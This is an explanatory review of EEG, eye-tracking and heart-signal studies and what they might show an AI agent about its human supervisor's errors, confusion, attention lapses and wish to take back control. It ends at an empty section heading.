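Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, studied reactions to AI hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. They recorded EEG from 27 people who looked at a picture for six seconds and then read an AI-written sentence about it, one word every 750 milliseconds. Half of the sentences contained an error. After each sentence, participants judged whether it matched the picture, and they were right 84 per cent of the time.

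False words that participants recognised as false produced a larger N400 than true words. They also produced a larger P600, a positive wave around 600 milliseconds that researchers associate with going back over a sentence that doesn't fit. Zhu and colleagues then trained decoders to tell the two kinds of word apart. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a decoder scores a randomly chosen false word higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best decoder for single words reached 0.94 when trained on data from the person it was tested on, and 0.86 when trained on data from the other 26 participants.

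For errors that participants missed, the results ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, which is close to chance. An agent could not use such a decoder to find mistakes its user had overlooked. At best, it could detect the mistakes the user had noticed sooner.

The missed errors also provide a check on the decoders. They were false words too, so a decoder that relied only on some feature of the text should have detected them. But the check is weak because participants missed only about seven errors each. The small number may also explain why the decoders could not distinguish noticed errors from missed ones, even though they separated noticed errors from true words well.

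The high scores are also less relevant to ordinary use because participants were searching for errors. A false word was therefore the target they were waiting for, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people give more attention to words that matter for their task. A high AUC doesn't guarantee useful alerts either. When the decoder with the highest word-level AUC was used to make yes-or-no decisions, it detected 57 per cent of the false words that participants had noticed, and 37 per cent in people it had not been fitted to.

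In one comparison, EEG detected hallucinations better than four automatic checks, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.85 to 0.89. But that analysis averaged brain responses over all 27 participants, and an agent with a single user would have only that person's responses.

### Can a decoder tell disagreement from agreement?

Gherman and Zander tried to decode three kinds of reaction to single words, as a first step towards chatbots that respond to their users' brain activity. They recorded EEG with 64 electrodes and analysed data from 13 students. Both researchers worked for Zander Labs, so they had a commercial interest in the technology.

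In the factual task, participants read 160 statements one word at a time. The last word made each statement true or false, as in "A baby cat is called a puppy." In the moral task, they watched 16 news clips and read ten comments after each. The last word of each comment showed which side it took. The researchers had selected participants by questionnaire for similar views on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, so they could predict which comments participants would reject. Participants pressed a key after each statement to give their own judgement, and the researchers discarded statements where that judgement differed from the prediction.

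The decoder worked like the one in the previous section, but it used 768 numbers from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the word. Gherman and Zander fitted it to 80 per cent of each person's data and tested it on the rest.

| Comparison | Accuracy in calibration | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Morally charged word or neutral word | 78% | 76% |
| False statement or true statement | 66% | 62% |
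| Disagreement or agreement with a moral comment | 49% | 52% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent in each row. The highest score comes from the least controlled comparison, between morally charged and neutral words. The charged words always ended the sentence and followed a cross on the screen, while neutral words such as "should" and "concept" came from the middle. Gherman and Zander acknowledge that the decoder may have responded to a word's position or its importance to the sentence. When they compared words expressing agreement and disagreement, both kinds came at the end, and the decoder could not tell them apart. Andreessen had already found the same result, and adding emotional news clips did not help.

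The result for false statements is more encouraging, although it fell to 59 per cent after the researchers removed signals that probably came from outside the brain. Surprisingly, false statements produced no N400 effect, only a positive wave after about 500 milliseconds. No participant was a native English speaker, and people reading in a second language may predict the last word less strongly. A decoder that depends on the N400 might therefore fail for people using an agent in their second language.

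The statements were also far easier to judge than most claims in a chatbot's answer. Everyone knows what a baby cat is called, but the accountant may need a minute to decide whether a claim about tax treatment is true. Participants also went through a simulated chatbot conversation, which the study's proposal, *Implicit Human Feedback for Large Language Models* (2025), describes as the setting for testing the decoders. Gherman and Zander left the results of that conversation for a separate paper.

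### Moving the decoders into spoken conversation

In a January 2026 pilot study, *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Lucija Mihić Zidar and colleagues trained EEG decoders on simple laboratory tasks, then ran them while people talked to an AI. Four men took part, two in a test of mental workload and two in a test of agreement.

#### Workload in a spelling game

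Participants calibrated the workload decoder by alternating between ten seconds of continuous subtraction and ten seconds of relaxing with a pleasant memory. The decoder distinguished the two states with 67.8 per cent accuracy for one person and 81.0 per cent for the other. Accuracy above 54.1 per cent was statistically better than chance.

Participants then played ten rounds of a spelling game with a voice agent. The words became harder, from "book" in the first round to "antidisestablishmentarianism" in the ninth. In the first participant, decoded workload rose steadily, by 0.08 units per round (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.11). In the second, it rose by 0.07 units per round, but the rise was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.16). His decoded workload peaked around round seven and then fell. Mihić Zidar and colleagues suggest that he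 may have disengaged when the words became too difficult.

Only one of the two people showed a clear rise, and his decoder was the less accurate one. Difficulty also increased over time in both sessions, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to the trend. Longer words take longer to spell aloud, and speaking produces muscle activity that data cleaning may not remove completely. Playing the same words in a random order would help separate these explanations.

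Still, a decoder trained on silent arithmetic produced a plausible workload trend during speech. Workload lasts long enough that the decoder didn't need exact timing, which helped. Other researchers had already applied a decoder trained on arithmetic to reading and to mentally rotating objects.

In rounds four and seven of the game, the agent deliberately gave the wrong verdict on the participant's spelling. This was the closest these experiments came to an AI that misunderstands its user, since someone who spells a word correctly and hears "wrong" may well conclude that the agent misheard. The researchers included these errors for a later test with an error decoder, so the pilot has no results for them. The second participant's workload peaked in round seven, and the false verdict may have contributed to that peak.

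#### Agreement in a sentence-completion task

For the agreement decoder, the other two participants did a task adapted from the cursor experiment by Zander, Krol and colleagues. They watched a cursor jump around a grid of 16 points and mentally judged each jump as acceptable or not. The researchers counted jumps within 45 degrees of the direct line to the target as correct and those more than 90 degrees off as incorrect. The decoder's accuracy was 67.4 per cent for one participant and 64.1 per cent for the other, above the 56.2 per cent needed to beat chance.

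In the conversation, an AI presented ten pictures and spoke six sentences about each. Some sentences ended with the word most people would expect, such as "soup" in a sentence about adding chopped onions. Others ended with an odd word, such as "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold." After each sentence, participants rated how unexpected the last word was and said which word they had expected.

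The decoder's output rose and fell continuously, with no clear response to these final words. The same happened when the researchers ran it continuously on the cursor recordings used to fit it, so they did not run statistical tests on its output from the conversation. The study leaves open whether EEG can show agreement during a spoken conversation.

The decoder's accuracy explains much of this behaviour. The sum *w*·*x* + *b* produces a number for any stretch of EEG, even if nothing happened in it. An accuracy of 67.4 per cent implies that an average correct or incorrect jump moves the output about 0.41 units from zero, while noise gives it a standard deviation of about 0.90. Ordinary background activity therefore moves the output about twice as far as a typical jump does. These figures assume that the noise follows a bell curve, that correct and incorrect jumps are equally common and that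 the decoder is the best possible linear one. The decoder was also trained only on correct and incorrect jumps, so it had no examples of moments when nothing happened.

#### Why cursor jumps and sentences differ

A decoder that worked perfectly for the cursor might still fail for sentences. A cursor jump is instantaneous and goes either towards the target or away from it, whereas a spoken word lasts several hundred milliseconds, and a listener may recognise it before it ends or only afterwards. Whether the word fits depends on its meaning, the grammar and what the speaker seems to be trying to say.

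The brain's responses also differ in location and timing. The cursor response came mainly from the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, while the N400 is strongest further back on the head. Weights fitted to the cursor response may therefore emphasise the wrong electrodes and moments for detecting the N400.

The conversation also tested surprise rather than disagreement. Listeners can be surprised that Ariel tastes mould without objecting to the sentence, and they can object to a sentence they predicted word for word, as people often do when a politician they dislike is speaking. To test disagreement, researchers would need equally predictable sentences, some that participants accept and some that they reject.

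### What do studies of confusion measure?

Researchers don't agree on what confusion is, which makes it harder to detect when someone doesn't follow an explanation. According to *Invoking and identifying task-oriented interlocutor confusion in human-robot interaction*, different fields treat it as an emotion, a feeling tied to learning or a cognitive state. Studies also label it in different ways. *The Confrustion Constellation* (2025) lists learners' own reports, classroom observation, video, spoken accounts and physiological signals. Using physiological signals as the label would make a test of a brain or body decoder partly circular, because it would compare one physiological measure with another.

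#### EEG from students watching videos

Many claims about detecting confusion are based on one small set of recordings. Ten students each watched ten two-minute teaching videos while a headset recorded EEG from one electrode on the forehead. Half the videos covered easy topics such as basic algebra, and half covered hard ones such as quantum mechanics. Each recording is labeled with the video's intended difficulty and the student's own rating of how confused they felt.

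*Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (Hussein and Ouf, 2026) reports up to 78.5 per cent accuracy on nine of these students, compared with at most 55 per cent for simpler methods. The paper describes this at different points as detecting confusion, difficult content and cognitive load, but a hard video may not confuse a student who knows the subject.

The test was also lenient, because pieces of EEG from the same student, and even the same video, could appear in both the training data and the test data. The best result used pieces of raw EEG about a tenth of a second long, so a two-minute video contains about 1,200 of them, all with the same label. A decoder could then score well by recognising the recording session. Hussein and Ouf acknowledge this problem and published code for testing on students the decoder has never seen, but they published no results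 from such a test.

Kamrud, Borghetti and Schubert Kabban (2021), in *The Effects of Individual Differences, Non-Stationarity, and the Importance of Data Partitioning*, had already tested a different decoder on the same students' recordings. Its accuracy was 69 per cent when each student's data appeared in both training and testing, and 58.4 per cent on new students. They also found that the inputs to an earlier model, reported as 73 per cent accurate, included each video's preset difficulty label. A model can make a good guess about confusion from that label alone.

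#### Missing information and misleading code

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An EEG Study of a Confusing State Induced by Information Insufficiency*, tried to cause confusion more precisely by giving people mathematical problems that lacked information they needed. Alpha activity fell in brain regions related to calculation, whether the gap was obvious or hidden. Working on these problems is closer to the experience of not following an explanation than comparing algebra with quantum mechanics is. But alpha activity also falls when people work harder, and searching for missing information is hard work. The researchers labelled the state as confusion based on the design of the problems, so the drop in alpha doesn't by itself separate confusion from effort.

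*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) analyses EEG from 24 people reading short pieces of computer code. Code counted as "confusing" if it contained an "atom of confusion", a small pattern that programmers tend to misread, even if the participant understood it at once. The researchers used eye tracking for timing and averaged the recordings across participants. The averages can show which patterns cause trouble in general, but not whether a particular reader is confused.

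A more convincing experiment would show all participants the same explanation but give only half of them a definition they need to understand it. Text difficulty would then be the same for both groups, and the researchers could check comprehension with questions afterwards. They would still need to show that the decoder responds to confusion and not just to the extra effort of making sense of the text.

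#### Eye movements

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), a study of people reading AI responses, explains that readers' eyes pause to take in information and then make quick jumps, during which they take in almost nothing. The pauses are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. From these, software can calculate the total time a person spends on each word and count returns to earlier text. Confused readers may pause for longer and go back more often.

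But careful readers do the same, and everyone spends more time on long or rare words. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), a survey of datasets, notes that many factors influence eye movements in reading. Researchers use these movements to estimate comprehension and to infer other characteristics of readers.

Slow reading can look like confusion. In a made-up example, one accountant reads a 20-word sentence at 250 milliseconds per word, then spends two seconds rereading a phrase that makes no sense. Another understands everything but reads at 350 milliseconds per word. Both spend seven seconds on the sentence. Before treating extra time as a sign of confusion, a system would have to compare each person with their own usual speed and adjust for the length and rarity of the words. Reading speed can't explain the results of experiments that present one word at a time at a fixed pace, such as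 those by Zhu and colleagues and by Gherman and Zander. But the fixed pace also prevents rereading, which is one of the most useful clues to confusion in ordinary text.

Even with these adjustments, the system needs good examples of real confusion to learn from. Researchers usually ask learners to rate their confusion at intervals, so one rating may cover several minutes even if the learner was confused for only ten seconds. *Metacognitive effects of confusion during learning*, a dissertation, tried continuous reporting instead, with 14 students in an in-depth study and 280 in an online experiment. The resulting labels show much more precisely when confusion occurs, but reporting gives learners a second task while they read, which may change their eye movements and raise their workload.

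## Can the signals show that a supervisor's attention has lapsed?

An accountant who overlooks a wrong deletion produces no error response for a decoder to find. To guard against this, the agent would have to detect beforehand that its supervisor had stopped paying attention. Like workload, attention usually changes over minutes, so a slow signal can be useful. But people stop paying attention for different reasons, and each needs a different response from the agent.

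### Four kinds of lapse

Drowsiness makes a person less alert to everything. If the accountant is nodding off, the agent should stop treating silence as approval, postpone any step it can't undo and suggest a break. Mind wandering is harder to notice, because the accountant's eyes may stay on the spreadsheet while they plan dinner. A short question about the work, such as whether refunds should count as sales, may be enough to return their attention to it.

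An accountant who answers emails while the agent works is alert but paying attention to something else. The agent can save up its decisions and show what has changed when the accountant returns. An overloaded accountant is trying to follow the agent but can't keep up, perhaps because three agents are asking for approval at once. In that case, the agent should slow down and ask for less. A loud alert might help a drowsy supervisor but would make things worse for an overloaded one, so the agent can't choose the right response from a single "low attention" score.

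### Why reliable systems are hard to watch

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Watching takes effort and offers little stimulation. Comstock, Harris and Pope of NASA's Langley Research Center wrote in *Physiological Assessment of Task Underload* that the long-term aim of research on underload, boredom and complacency was to detect the states that harm performance and then intervene.

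People also have a sensible reason to check a reliable agent less. Suppose 80 per cent of wrong deletions and 10 per cent of correct ones look odd at a glance. If one deletion in five is wrong, an odd-looking deletion has a 67 per cent chance of being a mistake. If the agent improves until only one in 200 is wrong, that chance falls to about 4 per cent. An accountant who then stops investigating odd-looking deletions will nearly always be right, but will occasionally miss a wrong one.

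Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, studied supervision in a real automated car on a test track. Each of 23 people made three 17-minute trips, one driving, one constantly supervising the car, and one relying on the car to warn them if they needed to take over. When they relied on warnings, they reported less workload than on either of the other trips. Compared with when they drove, they also reported more sleepiness and had more alpha activity and less theta activity at the front of the head.

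The trip with constant supervision, which is closest to the accountant's job, did not differ from manual driving in reported workload or in these EEG measures. The experiment therefore shows that people relax when they expect a warning, but not that 17 minutes of active supervision makes them drowsy. But many software agents work like the car on the third trip: they run alone and request approval when they judge it necessary.

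The EEG differences were also small. Alpha activity was about 0.4 standard deviations higher on the third trip than during manual driving. If the readings follow a bell curve, a system with one reading and no baseline for that person would identify the correct trip out of the two about 58 per cent of the time.

### The engagement index

The best-known EEG measure of attention is the engagement index,

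*E* = *β* / (*α* + *θ*),

where each letter stands for the power, or strength, of the signal in one frequency band. Theta covers roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second, alpha 8 to 13 and beta 13 to 22. According to *AttentivU*, which describes a system that monitors engagement during learning, the index assumes that beta power rises with mental activity, while more alpha and theta accompany lower alertness. The index should therefore be high in someone who is concentrating and low in someone who is resting.

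Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, chose this formula while studying automated flight decks at NASA. They tried to keep people involved by changing how much of the work the computer did. The computer handed the person a task when the index fell and took it back when the index rose. If an index follows engagement, this rule should keep it within a narrow range. Reversing the rule should make the index unstable, because a disengaged person would get even less to do. Of the formulas they compared, beta divided by the sum of alpha and theta behaved most as expected.

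The original experiment tested only six people, as Freeman (1995) pointed out in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*. Freeman repeated it with 36 people, who used a joystick for a tracking task whenever the computer gave them control. The same formula again performed best. Tracking error averaged 11.07 under the stabilising rule, 8 per cent lower than the 12.03 under the reversed rule, though Freeman had performance data from only 18 people. Freeman did not compare either rule with a system that ignored the EEG, so the stabilising rule may have reduced error or the reversed rule may have increased it.

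These experiments support using the index to run a feedback loop, but they are weaker evidence that it measures attention. People who take over a tracking task also start moving a joystick, and that movement could itself change the index. Movement would not help distinguish an accountant who is concentrating from one who is daydreaming, since both may keep their hands still.

#### Why the index is not specific to attention

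The most obvious problem is that more theta lowers the index, which suggests the person is less alert, but Figalová and colleagues interpret more theta at the front of the head as a sign of higher workload. *EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration* cites an earlier finding that people produced more of this theta when playing video games than when watching a boring animation.

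In a made-up example, the accountant normally has a beta power of 6, an alpha power of 10 and a theta power of 10, so the index is 6/20 = 0.30. When they concentrate on a difficult formula, alpha falls to 8 and theta rises to 14. When they grow drowsy, alpha rises to 12 and theta stays at 10. In both cases the index falls to 6/22, or about 0.27, so the agent can't use it to distinguish hard work from drowsiness.

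The index depends on where the electrodes sit. Freeman recorded from the top and back of the head, whereas many cheap headsets record from the forehead, where theta from mental effort tends to be stronger. Muscles in the forehead and jaw also produce signals in the beta band, so a frown can raise the index. Studies also define the bands differently. Freeman counted activity at 12 cycles a second as alpha, which lowers the index, but in *AttentivU* it counts as beta, which raises it.

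Researchers also use the index to measure different things. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* calls it a widely used measure of mental workload. The review *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance* reports that the index falls during long vigilance tasks and rises with task load. A high value could therefore come from an attentive supervisor or an overloaded one.

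A high value also doesn't show what the person is attending to. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* cites a study of real flights in which difficult conditions raised the index and pilots missed more of the sounds they were meant to detect, probably because flying took up most of their attention. An accountant absorbed in a tax return could likewise have a high index and not notice the agent deleting rows in another window.

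### Systems that tried to win attention back

*Pay Attention! Designing Adaptive Agents that Monitor and Improve User Engagement* (Szafir and Mutlu, 2012), an early experiment, measured whether people learned more when a teaching robot responded to drops in their attention. Thirty people wore a cheap EEG headset while a humanlike robot told them a three-minute story, as a baseline, and then a ten-minute Japanese folk tale. For one group, the robot raised its voice and gestured whenever the engagement index dropped. For a second group it did so at random times, and for a third it did neither.

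Afterwards the robot asked 14 questions about the folk tale. People whose robot had responded to their EEG answered 9.00 correctly on average, compared with 7.44 in the random group and 6.30 in the third. The 43 per cent improvement in learning over the third group was statistically significant (p = 0.022).

The comparison with the random group matters more for judging the EEG, because it separates the effect of good timing from that of a livelier storyteller. The difference from the random group was not significant (p = 0.118), so the experiment did not establish a benefit from EEG timing, though with ten people in each group it could easily have missed one. Szafir and Mutlu also confirmed that the index fell around the moments their software had identified as lapses. This shows that the software could detect falls in the index, but not that listeners had stopped paying attention.

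The AI tutor in *NeuroChat* (Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) supplies the same index to a language model. The researchers calibrated the index for each person with two minutes of relaxation and two minutes of a word game, setting the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. While the person read an answer, the software averaged the index over the last 15 seconds. When they began to type, it stopped updating the score and added it to their next message, hidden from view. The language model then used the score to adjust its explanation, following general guidance rather than fixed rules.

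The guidance given to the model shows how loosely the score was defined. When Baradari and colleagues first asked the model to optimise for engagement, its answers often became too casual and upbeat. The teaching improved when they described the same score to it as a stand-in for cognitive load.

The researchers analysed data from 24 people, who each spent 20 minutes with NeuroChat and 20 minutes with an ordinary AI tutor, learning about *Tyrannosaurus rex* in one session and the Taiping Rebellion in the other. The index was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher with NeuroChat. The difference was significant after adjusting for session order (p = 0.029), but not without that adjustment (p = 0.063). Fourteen participants described NeuroChat as more lifelike, creative or engaging.

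Participants did not learn measurably more with NeuroChat. Quiz scores averaged 61.0 per cent with it and 60.7 per cent with the ordinary tutor, and essay scores were also similar. Baradari and colleagues suggest that one short session may be too little to show a benefit, and acknowledge that high engagement can reflect overload, confusion or frustration.

NeuroChat also had no equivalent of Szafir and Mutlu's random group. The two tutors had different instructions, and NeuroChat asked more questions and chatted more. That style might have raised the index even if the scores had been meaningless. Giving NeuroChat another participant's scores would test this, since any remaining benefit could not come from responding to the user's own brain signals.

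### Can EEG predict a good takeover?

The practical test of a supervisor's attention is how they respond when the system needs help. Two driving experiments that used EEG recorded before a takeover request reached opposite conclusions.

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *EEG-Based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance*, recruited 72 people at Shenzhen University and used data from 69. The participants typed on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself at 100 kilometres an hour. Eight times, they were prompted to take over about ten seconds before the car would reach a hazard. Three trained raters scored the takeovers from video, and the researchers used the scores to class each takeover as good, medium or poor. The best decoder put 84.2 per cent of the examples in the right category, whereas always guessing "medium" would have been right about 40 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 68.9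 per cent for poor takeovers, which are the most important to predict.

*Can EEG Measurements be Used to Estimate the Performance of Taking over* (van Miltenburg, Lemmers and colleagues, Netherlands Aerospace Centre, 2022) reports a simulator study of 23 people. During automated driving, participants played an easy or a hard version of the game Snake, or had no other task. After a warning, they took 1.18 seconds to brake when they had no other task and 1.41 seconds when they were playing the hard version. EEG power in all three frequency bands differed between these conditions, but was not related to how quickly people braked.

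| | Shenzhen study | NLR study |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 69 | 23 |
| Other task | Typing on a tablet | Easy Snake, hard Snake or none |
| EEG before the request | 20 seconds, cut into overlapping 3-second pieces | Six periods of 10 to 110 seconds |
| EEG measures | 130, selected from 480 | Three, each from a single electrode |
| Measure of the takeover | Quality, rated from video | Time until braking |
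| Finding | 84.2 per cent accuracy in three categories | No relation to reaction time |

The studies may disagree partly because they tried to predict different things. A driver can brake quickly and then steer badly, which a video rating would capture but a reaction time would not. The Shenzhen decoder could combine many electrodes, whereas the NLR team looked at one band at a time. With only 23 people, the NLR study may also have missed a weak relation.

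But the Shenzhen result may also be too high because of how Huang and Zhang tested the decoder. They cut each 20-second recording into 18 three-second pieces, all with the same label, and each piece overlaps the next by two seconds. They then divided the data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, but don't say whether they kept all the pieces from one takeover, or one driver, in the same part. If they divided the pieces at random, there is a 96 per cent chance that a piece from the middle of a recording had at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. That would inflate the score, as Kamrud and colleagues found with recordings of students watching videos.

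The 84.2 per cent accuracy may not hold for new drivers, because no one has yet repeated the analysis on drivers the decoder has never seen. In the NLR study, every participant went through the conditions in the same order, so boredom or tiredness could explain some of the EEG differences. Playing Snake also involves eye and hand movements, which can affect EEG.

### What the eyes and heart can show

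Eye and heart measurements need no electrodes on the scalp, and for some lapses they are more direct.

| State | Eyes | Heart | What can mislead the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Slow blinks, drooping eyelids | Often slower | Looking down, reflections on glasses |
| Mind wandering | Gaze stays on the screen but follows the content less closely | No dependable pattern | Pausing to think about the work |
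| Distraction by another task | Gaze leaves the agent's work | Depends on the other task | Looking up a document needed to check the agent |
| Overload | Wider pupils | Often faster and less variable | Stress, dim light |

Gaze is the obvious choice for detecting distraction, because an eye tracker can detect almost immediately that the accountant is looking at another window. For drowsiness, a camera can measure how much of each minute the eyelids are mostly closed, but the person may already be very sleepy by the time this measure clearly changes. The same camera could let an employer see who is tired. Mind wandering is still difficult to detect, since someone can look straight at a number without taking it in.

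Combinations of these signals have predicted takeovers about as well as EEG. *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used physiological data and information about the driving environment to separate good takeovers from bad ones, with an accuracy of 84.3 per cent, as cited by Huang and Zhang. *Takeover quality prediction based on driver physiological state* (2023) also combined several physiological signals and reports accuracies between 85 and 90 per cent, depending on the time window. These figures can't be used to rank the sensors, because the studies used different drivers, tasks and definitions of a good takeover. They do show that an EEG decoder needs to perform better than a camera and a pulse sensor, as well as better than chance.

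Zhou, Yang and de Winter used eye tracking and drivers' own reports to predict situation awareness, which is how well a person understands what is happening around them. This is a more useful target than sleepiness or workload. For the accountant, it would mean knowing which rows the agent had deleted and why. The agent could collect labels for such a decoder by occasionally asking the accountant what it had just changed. It could also plant a harmless mistake in a preview and see whether the accountant catches it, much as airport security systems show screeners images of fake weapons. Both checks measure attention to the agent's work directly, but they interrupt the accountant.

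These experiments tested drivers, pilots and learners, not people supervising software agents. Kosmyna's *AI and the Brain* describes NeuroSkill, a set of tools for building agents that act on brain and body signals, but gives no results from people supervising such an agent. Response time matters in driving because a car at 100 kilometres an hour has to hand over control within seconds. A spreadsheet agent can usually wait, so an accountant's speed matters less than whether they understood a deletion before approving it, which neither braking time nor an engagement index measures.

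## Can the signals show that a person wants to take back control?

If the accountant reaches for the mouse while the agent is working, they may be about to take over the spreadsheet or may only want to scroll down. Wanting to take back control is easy to confuse with preparing to move and with disapproving of the agent's actions, and experiments have mostly measured those two states.

Disapproval, the wish to take control and hand movement can each occur without the others. An accountant who types "put those back" disapproves of the deletion but still wants the agent to do the repair. Another accountant may have no complaint about the agent's work but want to write the summary personally, because their name will be on it. Both also move their hands hundreds of times an hour for reasons unrelated to the agent. An agent that mistakes disapproval for a wish to take control will hand back a job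 that the person wanted it to fix.

### The readiness potential

In the second or so before a person moves voluntarily, the voltage over the top of the head slowly becomes more negative. Kornhuber and Deecke described this change, the readiness potential, in 1965. Their first published curve, an average over 512 left-hand movements, showed the change beginning 1 to 1.5 seconds before the hand moved (Schultze-Kraft, 2016, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*). The change may not be visible before a single movement, even if it is obvious in an average like this.

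The early part of the potential comes from areas near the midline of the brain that help prepare movements. The late part comes from the motor cortex and is stronger on the side opposite the moving hand. It can therefore suggest which hand is about to move, but neither part shows what the movement is for.

To detect the potential before the movement starts, a decoder has to run continuously and report a movement when its output crosses a threshold. *Action Prediction Based on Anticipatory Brain Potentials during Simulated Driving* (Khaliliardali, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015) cites two earlier analyses of recorded data. One detected 82.5 per cent of self-paced movements, on average 67 milliseconds before they began, and the other detected 76 per cent, on average 167 milliseconds before. The 67-millisecond average had a standard deviation of 121 milliseconds, so some of those detections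 came after the movement had started.

### Braking before the foot reaches the pedal

Detecting what a person intends a tenth of a second earlier matters more in driving than in office work. In 2011 a team led by Stefan Haufe tried to detect emergency braking early. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) reviews this experiment and other work from the same group. Eighteen people drove a simulated car at 100 kilometres an hour, 20 metres behind another car. Every 20 to 40 seconds the car in front braked sharply, and participants had to brake at once. The team recorded EEG and electrical activity from muscles at the shin and knee of the right leg. The EEG came from 59 places on the scalp, according to TU Berlin, which holds the data.

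Three brain responses overlapped after the brake lights came on. The visual areas responded to the lights, a positive wave further forward on the head reflected the judgement that they mattered, and a readiness potential preceded the movement of the foot. With the EEG and muscle signals, the system detected braking about 130 milliseconds earlier than from the pedals, which would shorten the braking distance by 3.66 metres at that speed. The time saved was about a fifth of the average reaction time of 660 milliseconds, as Scientific American's *Fast Brake* reported. A later experiment with 20 people in a real car on a test track found the same brain responses and again detected braking better with the extra signals.

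Haufe explained in The Engineer's *Drivers brain signals could help reduce braking distances* that the 130 milliseconds was "averaged over all potential detection thresholds". A lower threshold detects braking sooner but raises more false alarms. A carmaker would have to choose one threshold, and the average doesn't show how much time would be left at a false-alarm rate that drivers would accept.

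It is also unclear whether the system detected a decision to brake. Participants were told to brake every time the car in front did, so a decoder could do well by recognising the brain's response to brake lights, and a radar or camera could detect those lights without the driver wearing a cap. To distinguish the decision from the response to the lights, the researchers would need emergencies in which some drivers brake and others swerve. Benjamin Blankertz, one of the team, told Scientific American that a driver might prepare to brake and then decide that swerving was safer, and that the researchers could not tell from the brain signal when the decision became final.

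### Expected stops and chosen lane changes

Khaliliardali and colleagues gave drivers more warning. Eighteen people in a simulator saw a countdown from 4 to 1, followed by "Stop" or "Start", and then had to brake or accelerate immediately. A slow negative wave appeared in the last second of the countdown, when participants knew they would have to act next. The decoder distinguished this second from the earlier ones with an AUC of 0.83 for braking and 0.79 for accelerating, where 0.5 is chance. In a continuous test on recorded data, it detected 77 per cent of the actions, about 320 milliseconds in advance.

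These figures probably overstate what a live system could do. The researchers filtered the recordings with a method that also uses later measurements, so activity from the movement itself may have leaked into the seconds before it. The second before the action was also always the last in the countdown, so the decoder may have detected that participants were expecting the final word, whether or not they were preparing to move. Including some countdowns that ended in "Carry on" would have helped to separate expectation from preparation, provided participants could tell from the number 1 which ending was coming.

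Khaliliardali and colleagues suggest a use for the signal that does not depend on detecting a wish for control. If the car's sensors detect that a traffic light is turning red and there is no sign that the driver expects to brake, the car can warn the driver and begin to slow down gently. The missing signal suggests that the driver is not paying attention.

Lane changes are closer to taking control, because the driver chooses the moment. *Decoding neural correlates of cognitive states to enhance driving experience*, by Chavarriaga, Ušćumlić and colleagues, reviews work by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and Nissan, including an experiment in which six people changed lanes whenever they liked on a simulated motorway. Across their driving experiments, the researchers could decode brain signals from single occurrences better than chance, but less well than in controlled laboratory tasks.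 Six drivers are too few to show how well lane changes could be predicted for drivers in general. The researchers would leave the driver in charge and use EEG and the car's sensors to adjust the help the car offers.

### A duel with a computer

Even if a detector correctly predicts what a person is about to do, the person may still decide against it. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested this by having people play a game against a detector of readiness potentials. Participants sat with a foot near a floor button. Once a light had been green for two seconds, they could press the button whenever they wanted, and they won a point if the light was still green when they pressed. If the light turned red, they had to stop, and they lost a point if they pressed anyway.

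In the first stage the light turned red at random times. The researchers then trained a decoder to distinguish the 1.2 seconds of EEG before each movement from the 1.2 seconds before each round began. The decoder applied linear discriminant analysis, the method described earlier for error responses, to signals from 8 to 12 electrodes. In the next two stages it produced a new estimate every 10 milliseconds and turned the light red when it detected an upcoming movement. Twelve people took part, but the researchers dropped two after the first stage because the decoder performed near chance on their EEG.

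| What happened in a round | Interpretation | Approximate share once the decoder controlled the light |
|---|---|---|
| The person pressed while the light was green | The decoder missed the movement | One third |
| The light turned red and the person pressed anyway | The warning came too late | 20 per cent |
| The light turned red and the person began to move, then stopped | The person cancelled the movement late | 15 per cent |
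| The light turned red and the person did not move | The person cancelled early, or the decoder gave a false alarm | The remaining third |

Electrical activity in the calf marked the start of a movement. If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before this activity, people rarely moved. If it turned red later, they usually could not avoid starting, though they could sometimes stop before their foot reached the button. So a readiness potential that had begun a second earlier had not committed them to moving.

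The 200 milliseconds include the time it takes to see the light and react to it, so they don't directly measure when the brain commits to the movement. *Probing for Intentions* cites another method that puts the last moment for cancelling an action at about 130 milliseconds beforehand. Blankertz and colleagues expect this moment to vary from one movement to the next and doubt that anyone could identify it for a single movement.

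The last row of the table is the most troublesome for an agent, because a person who was about to press and changed their mind looks exactly like one who never meant to press. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues looked in these rounds for a second sign of preparation, a drop in certain EEG rhythms that accompanies movement. They found it on average when the decoder had triggered the red light, but not when the light had turned red at random. At least some of the decoder-triggered rounds were therefore probably real cancellations, but the average does not identify which ones.

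Suppose the accountant starts to reach for "undo", then sees a note explaining that a colleague entered all forty refunds twice, and drops the idea before touching the mouse. An agent that hands over the spreadsheet at the first sign of a movement would act on an intention that no longer exists. Blankertz and colleagues warn against triggering any critical action this way, because the time saved is the time in which the person could reconsider. A brief pause is safer than a handover, since the agent can carry on if the person does nothing, but frequent pauses would be a nuisance.

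### The error of looking backwards

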